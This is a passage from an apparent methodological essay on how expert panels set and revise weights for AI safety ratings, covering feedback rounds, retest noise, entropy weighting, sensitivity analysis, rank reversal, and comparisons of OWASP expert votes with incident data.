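| First round | 20% | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| The four move halfway to the fifth | 35% | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| The fifth moves halfway to the four | 20% | 35% | 23% | 27 |

In both cases the gap between the experts halves, from 30 points to 15, but the error halves in one case and grows in the other. We therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether the experts have become more accurate.

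The kind of feedback affects which outcome is more likely. If the experts see only a histogram, the fifth has the most obvious reason to move, because four colleagues disagree. If they see written reasons, the four can learn about the internal reports, as long as the fifth is free to describe them. Anonymity makes it easier for the fifth to hold out, but it also hides that this person has seen the evidence, which is what would make the others pay attention. The organisers can let experts describe the basis for their view without giving their name, for instance "I have read incident reports from two companies".

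Dropout can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Suppose that in the first round of a panel the size of Saeri and colleagues', the 214 people who will finish give an indicator an average weight of 0.30 and the 58 who will drop out give it an average of 0.45, so the overall average is 0.33. If the analysts count only the finishers in the last round, the average falls to 0.30 and the spread probably narrows too, even though nobody has changed an answer. Analysts can avoid this by comparing the first and last answers of the people who finished, and by checking whether those who dropped out started with different views.

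Murray, Quarks and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and make the same estimates as human experts. The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did, but that is no reason to trust them more, since all five are the same model. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, so at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong about those quantities. In early trials, a second round of estimates made no significant difference to their quality, so the researchers used only one.

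Experts don't always converge when they have the chance. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were AI experts who were worried about a catastrophe this century and skilled forecasters who mostly were not. They had incentives to exchange their strongest arguments and take the other side's view seriously, but neither group changed its estimate of the long-term risk.

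This is evidence that feedback does not always produce conformity, although Rosenberg and colleagues chose people with opposing views, who are probably harder to move than an ordinary panel. It also suggests that good arguments on both sides may not be enough to produce agreement. The participants did, however, name questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, and the gap between them shrank when they considered the next few centuries instead of the years to 2100. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous. A panel choosing weights could gain as much from finding that its members disagree about timing as from a new average.

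None of these AI studies can show that revision made the answers more accurate, because most of the outcomes they concern are not yet known. Saeri and colleagues' forecasts run to 2030, when someone could check whether the first or last round was closer. Weights can't be checked this way to the extent that they express values, so the best evidence available is the reasons for each change.

An AI panel of 15 could therefore begin by asking each expert privately about contradictions in their answers and saving the corrected answers as the first round. The organisers could then send back the five or six comparisons with the most disagreement, showing reasons from both sides before the histogram. Experts who change an answer would say why. "The others are probably right" should be an acceptable reason, because the analysts then know that the expert is relying on the group and has no new evidence.

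The published results should include the experts' answers from both before and after feedback. If the average weight of jailbreak resistance falls from 0.52 to 0.48 after feedback, system B replaces system A as the better-rated system. Readers should be able to see whether three experts changed their answers because they learned that a jailbreak test was flawed or because they saw that they were in the minority.

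## Judgements that change over time

An AI index that asks its panel for new weights every year will probably get different numbers each time. In the invented rating of systems A and B, suppose the average weight for jailbreak resistance rises from 0.45 to 0.51, so that A overtakes B. Part of any change is noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days without any new information. Another part may come from some experts leaving the panel and others replacing them. A could therefore overtake B without the experts having learned anything, though readers will assume they have.

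Turnover is easy to calculate if the organisers keep each expert's weights. For a panel that stays the same size, with s as the share of members who stay:

change in average = s × (change among those who stayed) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

Suppose ten of 15 experts stay on a panel and give the same answers in both years, averaging 0.48. The five who leave had averaged 0.39, and their five replacements average 0.57. The panel's average rises from 0.45 to 0.51 (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.18 = 0.06) entirely because its membership changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), which collects predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, follows named individuals for this reason.

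### How often people change their answers

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies that gave professionals the same task twice, in fields from medicine to business, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". There is still little evidence on how pairwise judgements of importance change over time, and the studies below come from outside AI.

The study most similar to a panel weighting indicators is *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* (Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues, 2023). Six experienced veterinary educators answered 52 questions about which of two characteristics matters more for students starting clinical training. When they answered the same questions eight weeks later, they gave the same answer 74% of the time (65% to 85% for individual educators). Random answers would have matched 50% of the time.

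The same educators looked much more reliable within a single sitting. They gave the same answer 92% of the time when a pair came up again in reverse order, and 97% of their groups of three comparisons contained no circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). An expert can therefore be highly consistent in one sitting and still change a quarter of their answers two months later, which a consistency ratio cannot detect. The study had only six participants and no record of what they learned in between, so it can't show how much of the change was noise.

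Shorter intervals leave less time for learning. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants chose their own more frequent answer over 99% of the time on easy pairs but 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Someone who gives the less frequent answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), close to the 26% among the veterinary educators.

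People changed their minds most often when they valued the two patients about equally, and they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests*, surveyed the same people three times over two years and found that they repeated their choices more consistently when they felt more certain of them. A panel's organisers should therefore expect comparisons near 1 to change most, and asking experts how sure they are would help to identify other comparisons that are likely to change.

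Weights calculated from a small set of answers can also change when the expert's priorities haven't. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger experiment, models from two of the same person's sessions made the same prediction for 80% to 83% of possible pairs, depending on the type of model. For a simulated participant who always followed a fixed rule, the agreement was still only about 89%. Roughly half of the apparent change in people's priorities therefore came from fitting models to only 60 answers at a time.

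Studies that asked for weights or rankings directly, without pairwise comparisons, also found changes:

- Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, collected weights repeatedly for a Swiss wastewater decision. The weights changed under both methods they tried, but less with swing weighting than with a variant that participants found slightly easier.
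- Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023), in *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, had 100 stakeholders rank objectives at workshops several months apart. Rankings often changed, for individuals and for whole groups, and the changes did not get steadily smaller. The objectives near the top were relatively stable.
- Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, used people's first and second sets of weights to choose between options. With the least reliable method, which starts by giving the least important item 10 points, both sets picked the same option only 75% of the time.

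The more comparisons an expert makes, the less one changed answer moves a weight. If an expert changes a 3 to a 5 and the analyst uses row geometric means, the ratio between the two indicators' weights is multiplied by (5/3)^(2/n) in a group of n indicators. That is a 41% increase in a group of three but 19% in a group of six. Shorter questionnaires have fewer answers to average out noise, and their stability also depends on which pairs they include. *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) starts with known weights for seven items, changes the matching comparisons by increasing amounts and searches for the largest resulting error in any weight. In its example, a questionnaire built around the two top-ranked items was somewhat more stable than one built around the best and the worst.

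Averaging over many people removes much of the noise. When Routh and colleagues split one group from their main survey into two random halves of 67 people, the two sets of importance ratings correlated at 0.92. Average ratings from a panel of 15 may be less stable.

### Telling noise from learning

The organisers can measure noise by repeating a few comparisons after an interval too short for the evidence to change, such as two weeks. They then repeat the same comparisons a year later with the same experts. Suppose one expert's weight for jailbreak resistance typically differs by 0.08 after two weeks and by 0.10 after a year, both measured as the standard deviation of the differences across the panel. If noise and real change are independent, their squares add up, so the real change has a standard deviation of:

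√(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06

Noise alone would give the average of 15 experts a standard error of 0.08/√15, or about 0.02. A fall in that average from 0.51 to 0.49 would put system B ahead of system A, but it would be no larger than the standard error.

Treating the two-week difference as pure noise, as this calculation does, is only approximately right. Experts may remember their first answers, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Shuffling the questions and swapping the left and right options makes this less likely. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, took both precautions in a larger kidney study. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were.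 Pure noise would produce the same disagreement at any interval, so the way some people decided must have changed.

That shift was not necessarily an improvement. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, which could be the result of reflection or of boredom after 60 comparisons per session. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems trained on people's judgements should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from boredom. Because the two can't be told apart from choices alone, as they acknowledge, a panel also has to ask for reasons.

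It is better to have experts answer without seeing last year's answers, then show them both answers wherever the two differ and ask what changed. If experts see the old answers first, many will simply confirm them, and the organisers will learn nothing about noise. Other people can check a reason such as "I now know that reporting rules caught two serious failures". "I don't know why I said 5" is just as useful, because organisers can then treat the change as noise. Experts can also invent a plausible reason for a random change, so reasons that name a specific event or test result deserve more trust than general ones.

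All of this depends on a fixed core of experts who answer every time, and people drop out quickly. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in the 2025 kidney study, 132 completed all five sessions. Repeated questions also try people's patience. *Development of a Quantitative Preference Instrument for Person-Centered Dementia Care* describes removing one repeated comparison from an AHP survey for people with dementia, because the first patient's test took over an hour and an expert warned that repetition might irritate patients. For an AI panel, repeating five or six comparisons is probably enough, provided they include some close calls.

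### Modelling an expert's day-to-day variation

Computer scientists have tried to build this variation into the calculation. In ordinary fuzzy logic, a measurement can belong to a category such as "low" to a degree between 0 and 1, and a fixed curve determines the degree. In 2007 Garibaldi and Ozen proposed letting the curve vary slightly each time the program runs. *Forecasting in Non-stationary Environments with Fuzzy Time Series* (2020) lists three ways to do this: move the curve along the measurement scale, make it wider or narrower, or add random noise to the degree of membership.

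The test case was a program that uses blood from the umbilical cord to assess whether newborns have been short of oxygen. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (Miller, Appleby and colleagues, 2013) describes how experts ranked 50 difficult cases from worst to best. The ordinary fuzzy program's ranking was very close to theirs, but it was the same every time. When its curves were allowed to vary, the program could also reproduce how much one expert varies over time and how much experts differ from one another.

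In *The Need for Fuzzy AI*, Garibaldi argues that a program that imitates experts should be allowed to vary in its answers, because experts vary too. The argument uses a version of the Turing test, in which a program is good enough to use if its answers to hard cases are statistically indistinguishable from those of a panel of experts.

Applied to pairwise comparisons, the method might turn an answer of 3 into the range (2, 3, 4) on one run and (2.3, 3.3, 4.3) on the next. Repeating the calculation a thousand times would show how much the weights move. However, someone has to decide how large the random shifts should be, and the only good basis for that is a retest of real experts, which would already measure the noise directly. Small random shifts around fixed settings also can't represent learning, which moves an expert's answers in one direction and keeps them there.

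### Experts' views of AI do move

The best recent evidence on how experts' views of AI change concerns forecasts, not weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question that its panel had first answered nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025. Panel members divided their probability among levels of impact that AI might reach by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity; and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

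The comparison covers only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so turnover can't explain the result. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Individual forecasts often moved much more. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so most of the large moves cancelled out. Some of these moves may have been noise, and the published summary gives no short-interval retest to compare them with. However, the average rose in both groups, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

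Opinions can also reverse. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that forecasters mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026. If weights had followed these forecasts, the weight of existential safety in an index might have risen, fallen and risen again in just over three years. But forecasts and weights are only loosely linked, because an expert who expects every AI risk to arrive sooner can keep the same weights.

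### When to ask again

A fixed timetable, such as every January, is the easiest to defend because nobody can accuse the organisers of choosing a convenient moment. It also means they have to publish results when little has changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), part of a planned series of regular revisions to AI forecasts, reported only slightly shorter timelines, but the forecasters had more confidence in their model and evidence. It is called "Q2.5" because the second-quarter update came out late while they finished other work.

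The weakness of a timetable is that AI can advance at any time, even while a survey is open. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who answered after that had evidence that earlier respondents lacked, and an organiser who didn't record the date of each answer could mistake the effect of new evidence for a difference of opinion.

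Asking again after a major event solves this problem but creates two risks. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), which draws on surveys about COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries, warns that important outside changes can make results depend on when researchers collected the data. A panel that answers the week after a serious cyberattack may give cybersecurity more weight than it would a month later. Organisers could also call an event "major" because they expect it to help their case. They can reduce both risks by publishing in advance which kinds of event will trigger a new round, and by waiting a few weeks after the event before asking.

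A sensible schedule is a full round every year, with a short extra round when a trigger occurs. The extra round only needs the comparisons that involve the affected indicator, so for one of six domains it needs five comparisons instead of 15. The organisers should keep the published weights when the change is within the measured noise, because changing them would alter companies' ratings for no reason.

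### Weights calculated from the data

Automatic updating doesn't involve experts. In *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025) propose a monitoring system that tracks indicators such as the density of sensitive words and the rate of abnormal requests to a model. The system weights these indicators by entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Some weights are still set by hand. For example, when calculating the share of abusive requests, the system gives prompt injection a weight of 0.6 and jailbreaks a weight of 0.4.

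For m systems, the analyst first divides each system's score on indicator i by the total for that indicator, which gives shares p₁ᵢ to pₘᵢ. The entropy of the indicator is:

Eᵢ = −(p₁ᵢ ln p₁ᵢ + … + pₘᵢ ln pₘᵢ) / ln m

It equals 1 if all the systems have the same score and falls as the scores spread out. *Biomimetic Material Selection for Therapeutic Microneedles*, a study that uses entropy weights beside AHP weights, gives the second step:

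wᵢ = (1 − Eᵢ) / [(1 − E₁) + … + (1 − Eₙ)]

Here are the results for three invented systems. The last column uses the same facts but records them as failures, so that 95% of jailbreaks blocked becomes 5% not blocked:

| | Scores of the three systems | Entropy weight | Entropy weight if recorded as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 95, 96, 97 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| Protection of personal data | 60, 70, 80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
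| Incident reporting | 20, 50, 80 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Entropy weighting gives more weight to indicators that vary more between the systems, even if they are not more important. Jailbreak resistance gets almost no weight because all three systems do well. It would get zero weight if all three blocked only 10% of attempts, although that is when readers would most need to know about it. Swing weighting also lowers an indicator's weight when its range narrows, but the expert still judges how much the remaining difference matters. The last column shows another serious problem, because how the data are recorded should not multiply a weight by several hundred.

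The method is reasonable for monitoring, where an indicator that suddenly starts to fluctuate may signal an attack. In a public rating, however, the weights could change whenever a company joined the index or improved its score. Data are more useful for deciding when to ask the experts again, for instance when an indicator's range has halved since the last round.

### Keeping the series comparable

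New weights change the composite scores even if the systems stay the same. Suppose a system's scores on two indicators go from (4, 8) to (5, 8), while the weights go from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6):

- Old index: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2
- New scores with old weights: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9
- New index: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

The index rises by 1.6, of which 0.7 comes from the better score and 0.9 from the new weights. In general, with 0 for the old date and 1 for the new one:

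change in index = sum of w₀(x₁ − x₀) + sum of (w₁ − w₀)x₁

The split depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst changes the weights first, the weights account for 1.2 and the score for 0.4, because the improved indicator now counts for less. Averaging the two orders gives 1.05 for the weights and 0.55 for the score. Any of these methods is acceptable as long as the organisers use the same one every year. Changing the scores first makes the middle figure, 5.9, easy to explain as what the system would have scored under last year's weights.

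That middle figure matters most for rankings. If a second system stays at (8, 4), the new weights lower its score from 6.8 to 5.6, and the first system overtakes it. Under the old weights, the second system would still lead by 6.8 to 5.9. When a company loses its lead this way, it and its customers deserve to know that the panel's new weights were responsible.

Organisers should publish each new edition with both the old and the new weights, and recalculate earlier editions with the new weights where the data exist. Comparisons with earlier years can only cover indicators that existed then. Organisers should also avoid changing the method and the panel in the same year, because a change of method can also shift the weights. In *Does technique matter*, a pilot study of ways to set weights, the agreement between the same person's weights under different techniques was only 0.42 to 0.66. If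 a question has to change, asking both the old and the new version in one round shows how much of the difference in answers comes from the wording.

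## Testing whether the weights can be trusted

No test can prove that a panel chose the right weight for jailbreak resistance, because there is no known correct value to compare it with. Analysts can still check whether a rating changes little under other reasonable weights, whether each indicator has the influence its weight suggests, and whether the scores fit evidence from outside the panel. Each check can reveal a specific fault for the organisers to investigate, but a rating that passes all three may still reflect values that a reader doesn't share.

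### How wrong could AGISE's weights be?

Sensitivity analysis means recomputing a rating under other plausible weights to see whether the result changes. AGISE, the security scheme whose experts gave most of the weight to network and data security, is a good example because Chen and colleagues published category scores for two datasets, taken from two types of AI model. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means a greater threat. The last column multiplies each weight by the difference between the two scores.

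| | Weight | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 0.3949 | 7.313 | 9.026 | +0.68 |
| Model reliability | 0.0485 | 8.944 | 5.346 | −0.17 |
| Service security | 0.1482 | 9.138 | 8.752 | −0.06 |
| Data security and privacy | 0.4084 | 4.761 | 9.470 | +1.92 |
| **Total with the expert weights** | | **6.62** | **8.99** | **+2.37** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **7.54** | **8.15** | **+0.61** |

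Dataset 2 gets the higher total both times, but equal weights shrink the gap to about a quarter of its size.

The paper reports totals of 5 and 8, but its formula, which multiplies each category score by the category's weight and adds the results, gives 6.62 and 8.99. Rounding would give 7 and 9, and dropping the decimals 6 and 8, so neither explains both reported totals. Dataset 1's total would round to 5 only if data security had a weight of at least 71%, but its weight is 41%. The mismatch doesn't change which dataset scores higher. Readers can find it only because Chen and colleagues published the weights and category scores, which is a good reason to publish them.

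A more informative test is to ask how wrong the weights would have to be to change the order. Dataset 1 scores higher on model reliability and service security. If an analyst multiplies those two weights by some factor and divides the other two by the same factor, dataset 1 overtakes dataset 2 only when the factor exceeds about 3.3. Dataset 2 therefore stays ahead even if every weight is wrong by a factor of three in dataset 1's favour. That is reassuring, since one step on the 1 to 9 scale can double a ratio. But the order depends on the low weight the experts gave model reliability. If that weight rose from 5% to more than 43% and the others shrank in proportion, dataset 1 would lead.

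Another common approach is to draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each option comes first. If every possible set of four weights is equally likely, dataset 2 scores higher in about 67% of draws. The ranking looks much less secure by this test, but the draws include weights that hardly anyone would defend, such as 90% for service security. It is better to take the range of weights from the experts, for instance by testing each member's own weights.

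Experts who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on enough to rank the options. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which compares AI outputs on several criteria, replaces the single set of weights with every set that respects the trade-offs people have declared. For AGISE, two statements are enough to put Dataset 2 ahead: data security matters at least as much as model reliability, and network security at least as much as service security. Dataset 2's 4.7-point lead on data security is larger than its 3.6-point deficit on reliability, and its 1.7-point lead on network security is larger than its 0.4-point deficit on service security, so it comes out ahead under any weights that respect both statements. Experts who disagree about everything else could still endorse that result. The paper warns that ranking more pairs this way also risks ranking some of them wrongly, so organisers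 shouldn't declare a trade-off just to get a winner.

### Equal weights as a benchmark

Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes reviewed studies that predicted outcomes, such as students' later grades, from several measurements. Equal weights generally predicted better than experts' overall impressions, and did about as well as weights that researchers had fitted statistically to one sample and then applied to another. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to measure but poor at combining the measurements in their heads.

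One reason is that totals with different weights are often highly correlated. Suppose n indicators have the same variance, every pair of them has the correlation ρ, and S is the sum of the squared weights. The correlation between the weighted total and the simple average is then:

r = √( [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / [n(ρ + (1 − ρ)S)] )

For AGISE's weights, S is 0.347. If each pair of the four categories has a correlation of 0.5, r is 0.96, so the expert weights hardly matter for most systems. If the categories are uncorrelated, r is 0.85. If the correlation is −0.2, r falls to 0.68, so the weights matter most when systems that do well on one kind of safety tend to do badly on another.

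Dawes's studies can't show that equal weights are right for AI ratings, because the studies had an outcome to predict and AI ratings usually don't. But equal weights still give a panel a baseline for judging its own weights. If both sets of weights rank the systems in the same order, nobody needs to argue about the weights. If the orders differ, the organisers should be able to identify the judgement that causes the difference and defend it. Even when the two sets of scores correlate highly across many systems, they may rank two close systems differently.

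*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) rates language models for financial work on seven dimensions and weights them equally in its headline scores. It justifies this on the grounds that the gap between the frontier models and the open-weight baseline is too large for any plausible weights to reverse. This is certainly true if the frontier models score higher on every dimension. Otherwise, it would help to state the weights at which the order changes.

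The most rigorous way to set weights, according to the same paper, is for a company to record whether its reviewers accept or reject each piece of AI-assisted work, and then fit the weights that best predict those decisions from the seven scores. The decisions supply the outcome that most ratings lack. But the weights would reflect what reviewers notice, so a harmful error that they tend to miss would get too little weight.

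### Weight and influence

An indicator's influence on a ranking can differ from its weight when indicators are correlated or vary by different amounts, as the example of the dean and the professors showed. AGISE's data security category has 41% of the weight but accounts for 81% of the gap between the two datasets, because the datasets differ most in that category.

Becker, Saisana, Paruolo and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, measure influence as the share of the variation in the total that someone could predict from one indicator alone:

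influence of i = variance of the expected total given xᵢ / variance of the total

When the relationship between an indicator and the total is a straight line, the indicator's influence equals the squared correlation between the two. Suppose three indicators vary equally and have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the second and third have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with the first, the influences are 0.53, 0.43 and 0.43. These add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators share part of their influence. The first indicator has twice the weight of each of the others but only about a quarter more influence.

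Negative correlations can have an even larger effect. Training that makes a model refuse more jailbreaks may also make it refuse more harmless requests. If two such indicators vary equally, have a correlation of −0.5 and get weights of one third and two thirds, the first has no correlation with the total. It therefore has no influence on what separates the systems in the current group. Because of its weight, a company would still gain a third of a point in the total for each point it improved on that indicator.

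Becker and colleagues also offer a procedure for finding weights that give each indicator the influence the index's developers want. This is risky for a typical AI rating. With nine companies, as in the AI Safety Index, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the adjusted weights would depend heavily on chance. They would also change whenever a company joined. It seems wiser to keep the panel's weights, publish the influences beside them, and ask the panel about any large gap between the two.

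### When a new system changes the order of the others

AHP can use pairwise comparisons to score the systems as well as to weight the indicators. In its original form, it divides each system's score on an indicator by the sum of all the systems' scores. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding an option can then reverse the order of two others, an effect known as rank reversal. Here are their numbers, with AI systems in place of their abstract options and a weight of one third for each indicator:

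| | Jailbreaks | Data protection | Incident reporting | Total | Total after H joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | **0.37** |
| System F | 9 | 1 | 9 | **0.47** | 0.29 |
| System G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| System H, a copy of F | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

F ranks first until an exact copy of it is added, and then E ranks first. The copy raises the sum of the jailbreak scores from 11 to 20, which nearly halves every system's share of that indicator, but it raises the sum for data protection only from 11 to 12. F's overall score depends mostly on its jailbreak score, so it falls much more than E's.

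Saaty and other defenders of AHP replied that a reversal can be reasonable, because people sometimes value a thing less when there are more like it. For other cases they added an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that indicator instead of by the sum of the scores. F then leads E by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy. But a newcomer that sets a new best score can still cause a reversal. If H instead scored 18 on jailbreaks and 1 on everything else, E would lead F by 0.65 to 0.54, although H would get only 0.41.

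The argument from scarcity is unconvincing for a safety rating, because a system doesn't become less safe when a competitor releases a copy of it. Such copies are also realistic, since anyone can publish a slightly altered version of an open-weight model. The solution is to use pairwise comparisons only for the weights and to score each system on a scale with fixed end points, so that a new system can't affect the others' totals. Min-max scaling based on the best and worst systems in the current group doesn't prevent this effect.

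### Votes compared with incidents

Some checks use evidence from outside the panel. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared practitioners' opinions with records of real incidents. Lambros and Wilson help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document.

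About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance, without comparing them in pairs. To compare with these scores, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 reports from public databases and obtained usable labels for 6,639. Three language models sorted the reports into the 20 categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for sorting errors.

The two rankings agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.20 for the 17 risks that the data could measure. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with no real agreement and also with a fair amount of it. These were the largest differences:

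| Risk | Rank by votes | Rank by incidents | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model) | 1 | 12 | Developers defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed |
| Poisoning an AI agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 | The threat is new and few reports exist |
| Attacks through the tools an agent uses | 7 | 16 | The threat is new and few reports exist |
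| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | The category takes in many deepfake stories |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 | The category is broad and covers harm caused by AI, not only flaws in it |

Both sources have biases. Voters tend to remember what they have read about recently, and last year's list influences them. Public databases leave out incidents that nobody reported, and this collection contains 6,297 security reports but only 342 reports of wider harm. The models' accuracy in sorting reports also varied widely by category. In some categories, 93% of the reports they placed there were correct, but in the category for attacks on the databases that supply models with text, only 13% were. Lambros and Wilson checked this accuracy by hand for security reports only. A single reviewer prepared the answer key of 1,200 reports and overruled the models' majority on 553 of them.

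Even perfect incident records would not show which ranking is right, because they measure how often something happened, while the voters judged importance. A risk that developers control well will produce few incidents but may still deserve the most attention, since it would return if they relaxed their controls. A fairer test of the experts' knowledge would be to ask them how many incidents each category will produce next year, then compare their forecasts with the actual numbers.

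Lambros and Wilson describe a blend that weights the votes at 75% and the incident data at 25%. They reason that the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and that the data are too noisy to overturn it. Three risks take their position from the votes alone because the data can't measure them. The split is itself a weighting decision, so it is worth testing with a sensitivity analysis too. In a weighted average of the two ranks, misinformation would overtake prompt injection if the votes counted for less than about 45%. The actual blend uses scores instead of ranks and puts prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information together at the top. A simpler version based on ranks reverses the order of those two, and Lambros and Wilson sensibly decline to say which ranks first.

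They also call the expert ranking robust because four language models each re-sorted a test set of reports and did not improve on the incident ranking. Three of the four had sorted the reports originally, so the test was not very independent. It suggests that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which of these models sorts the reports, but it can't show that the votes are sound. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones might sort the reports better.

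The official list appeared on 3 August 2026 and follows the same broad tiers. OWASP (2026) describes it as the work of hundreds of experts, with research based on thousands of real incidents. That description doesn't make clear that, in the working group's ranking, about 29 votes counted for three times as much as the incidents.

### Testing a formula against its makers

Experts can also judge whole cases, and analysts can then compare those judgements with the formula's scores. The US standards agency NIST published such a test of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3 calculates the score from eight inputs, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Its maintainers had sorted a set of real flaws by severity, and contractors then built a formula to match that sorting. The formula includes a term raised to the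 15th power, and the specification doesn't explain why.

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested whether this formula reflects its maintainers' opinions:

1. They chose the 66 types of flaw that cover 90% of the entries in the US vulnerability database.
2. Twelve maintainers compared the types two at a time and answered that one was much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The software slotted each new type into those already sorted, so nobody had to compare all 2,145 pairs.
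3. The researchers combined the answers by vote, starting with the pairs on which the experts agreed most. They dropped 130 relationships that contradicted stronger ones, which left 16 groups in order of severity.
4. They looked for scores that respect this order and lie as close as possible to the official ones, and measured the distance.

The official scores were 0.13 points away on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 types fell into the wrong severity band. It missed by 0.2 points, within the 0.5 that the specification allows. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the average distance stayed at 0.13.

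Individual experts disagreed more than this close match suggests. Two experts typically gave different answers on 22.5% of pairs, and opposite answers on 14.4%. One of the twelve disagreed with the others on 82% of pairs, having entered every answer backwards. After checking with the expert, the researchers reversed the answers, which reduced the disagreement to 26%. A consistency ratio would not have revealed the mistake, because it stays the same when every answer is reversed.

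Another expert finished in 43 minutes, compared with an average of three and a half hours, and had the highest remaining disagreement. This expert offered to start again and took 48 minutes. The relationship changed for 28% of pairs, but using the second set of answers instead of the first barely changed the final result, because eleven other people were also voting.

The test was fairly lenient. Many sets of scores fit the experts' order, and the researchers picked the one closest to the formula. The maintainers also know the official scores well and may have been influenced by them despite being told to ignore them. The 66 types are under 3% of those with a score above zero, and nobody tested the formula on the rest. Most importantly, agreement with the maintainers doesn't show that a flaw with a score of 9 does more damage than one with a score of 7.

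A panel weighting AI indicators could run the same kind of test in an hour or two. After the experts compare the indicators, the organisers would show them a dozen pairs of invented systems with their full scores and ask which system in each pair is safer. If the rankings from the weighted totals often differ from the experts' answers, the weights don't express what the experts want. The test would have been useful for the health chatbot index, where importance ratings and pairwise comparisons produced very different weights for user experience.

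NIST's result does not apply to the current version, 4.0, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) dates to 1 November 2023. This version looks scores up in a table, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, and pairwise comparison is now used to produce the scores rather than test them. CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the developers of version 4.0 sorted about 15 million possible input combinations into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from the groups, and calculated an order of severity from the answers.

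Comparing whole cases lets experts express the view that poor incident reporting matters more when a system is also easy to jailbreak, which a sum with fixed weights cannot capture. However, the number of possible cases grows quickly as indicators are added. Four indicators with three levels each already make 81 combinations, so the approach suits a short list much better than one with 37 indicators.

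### Language models as panellists

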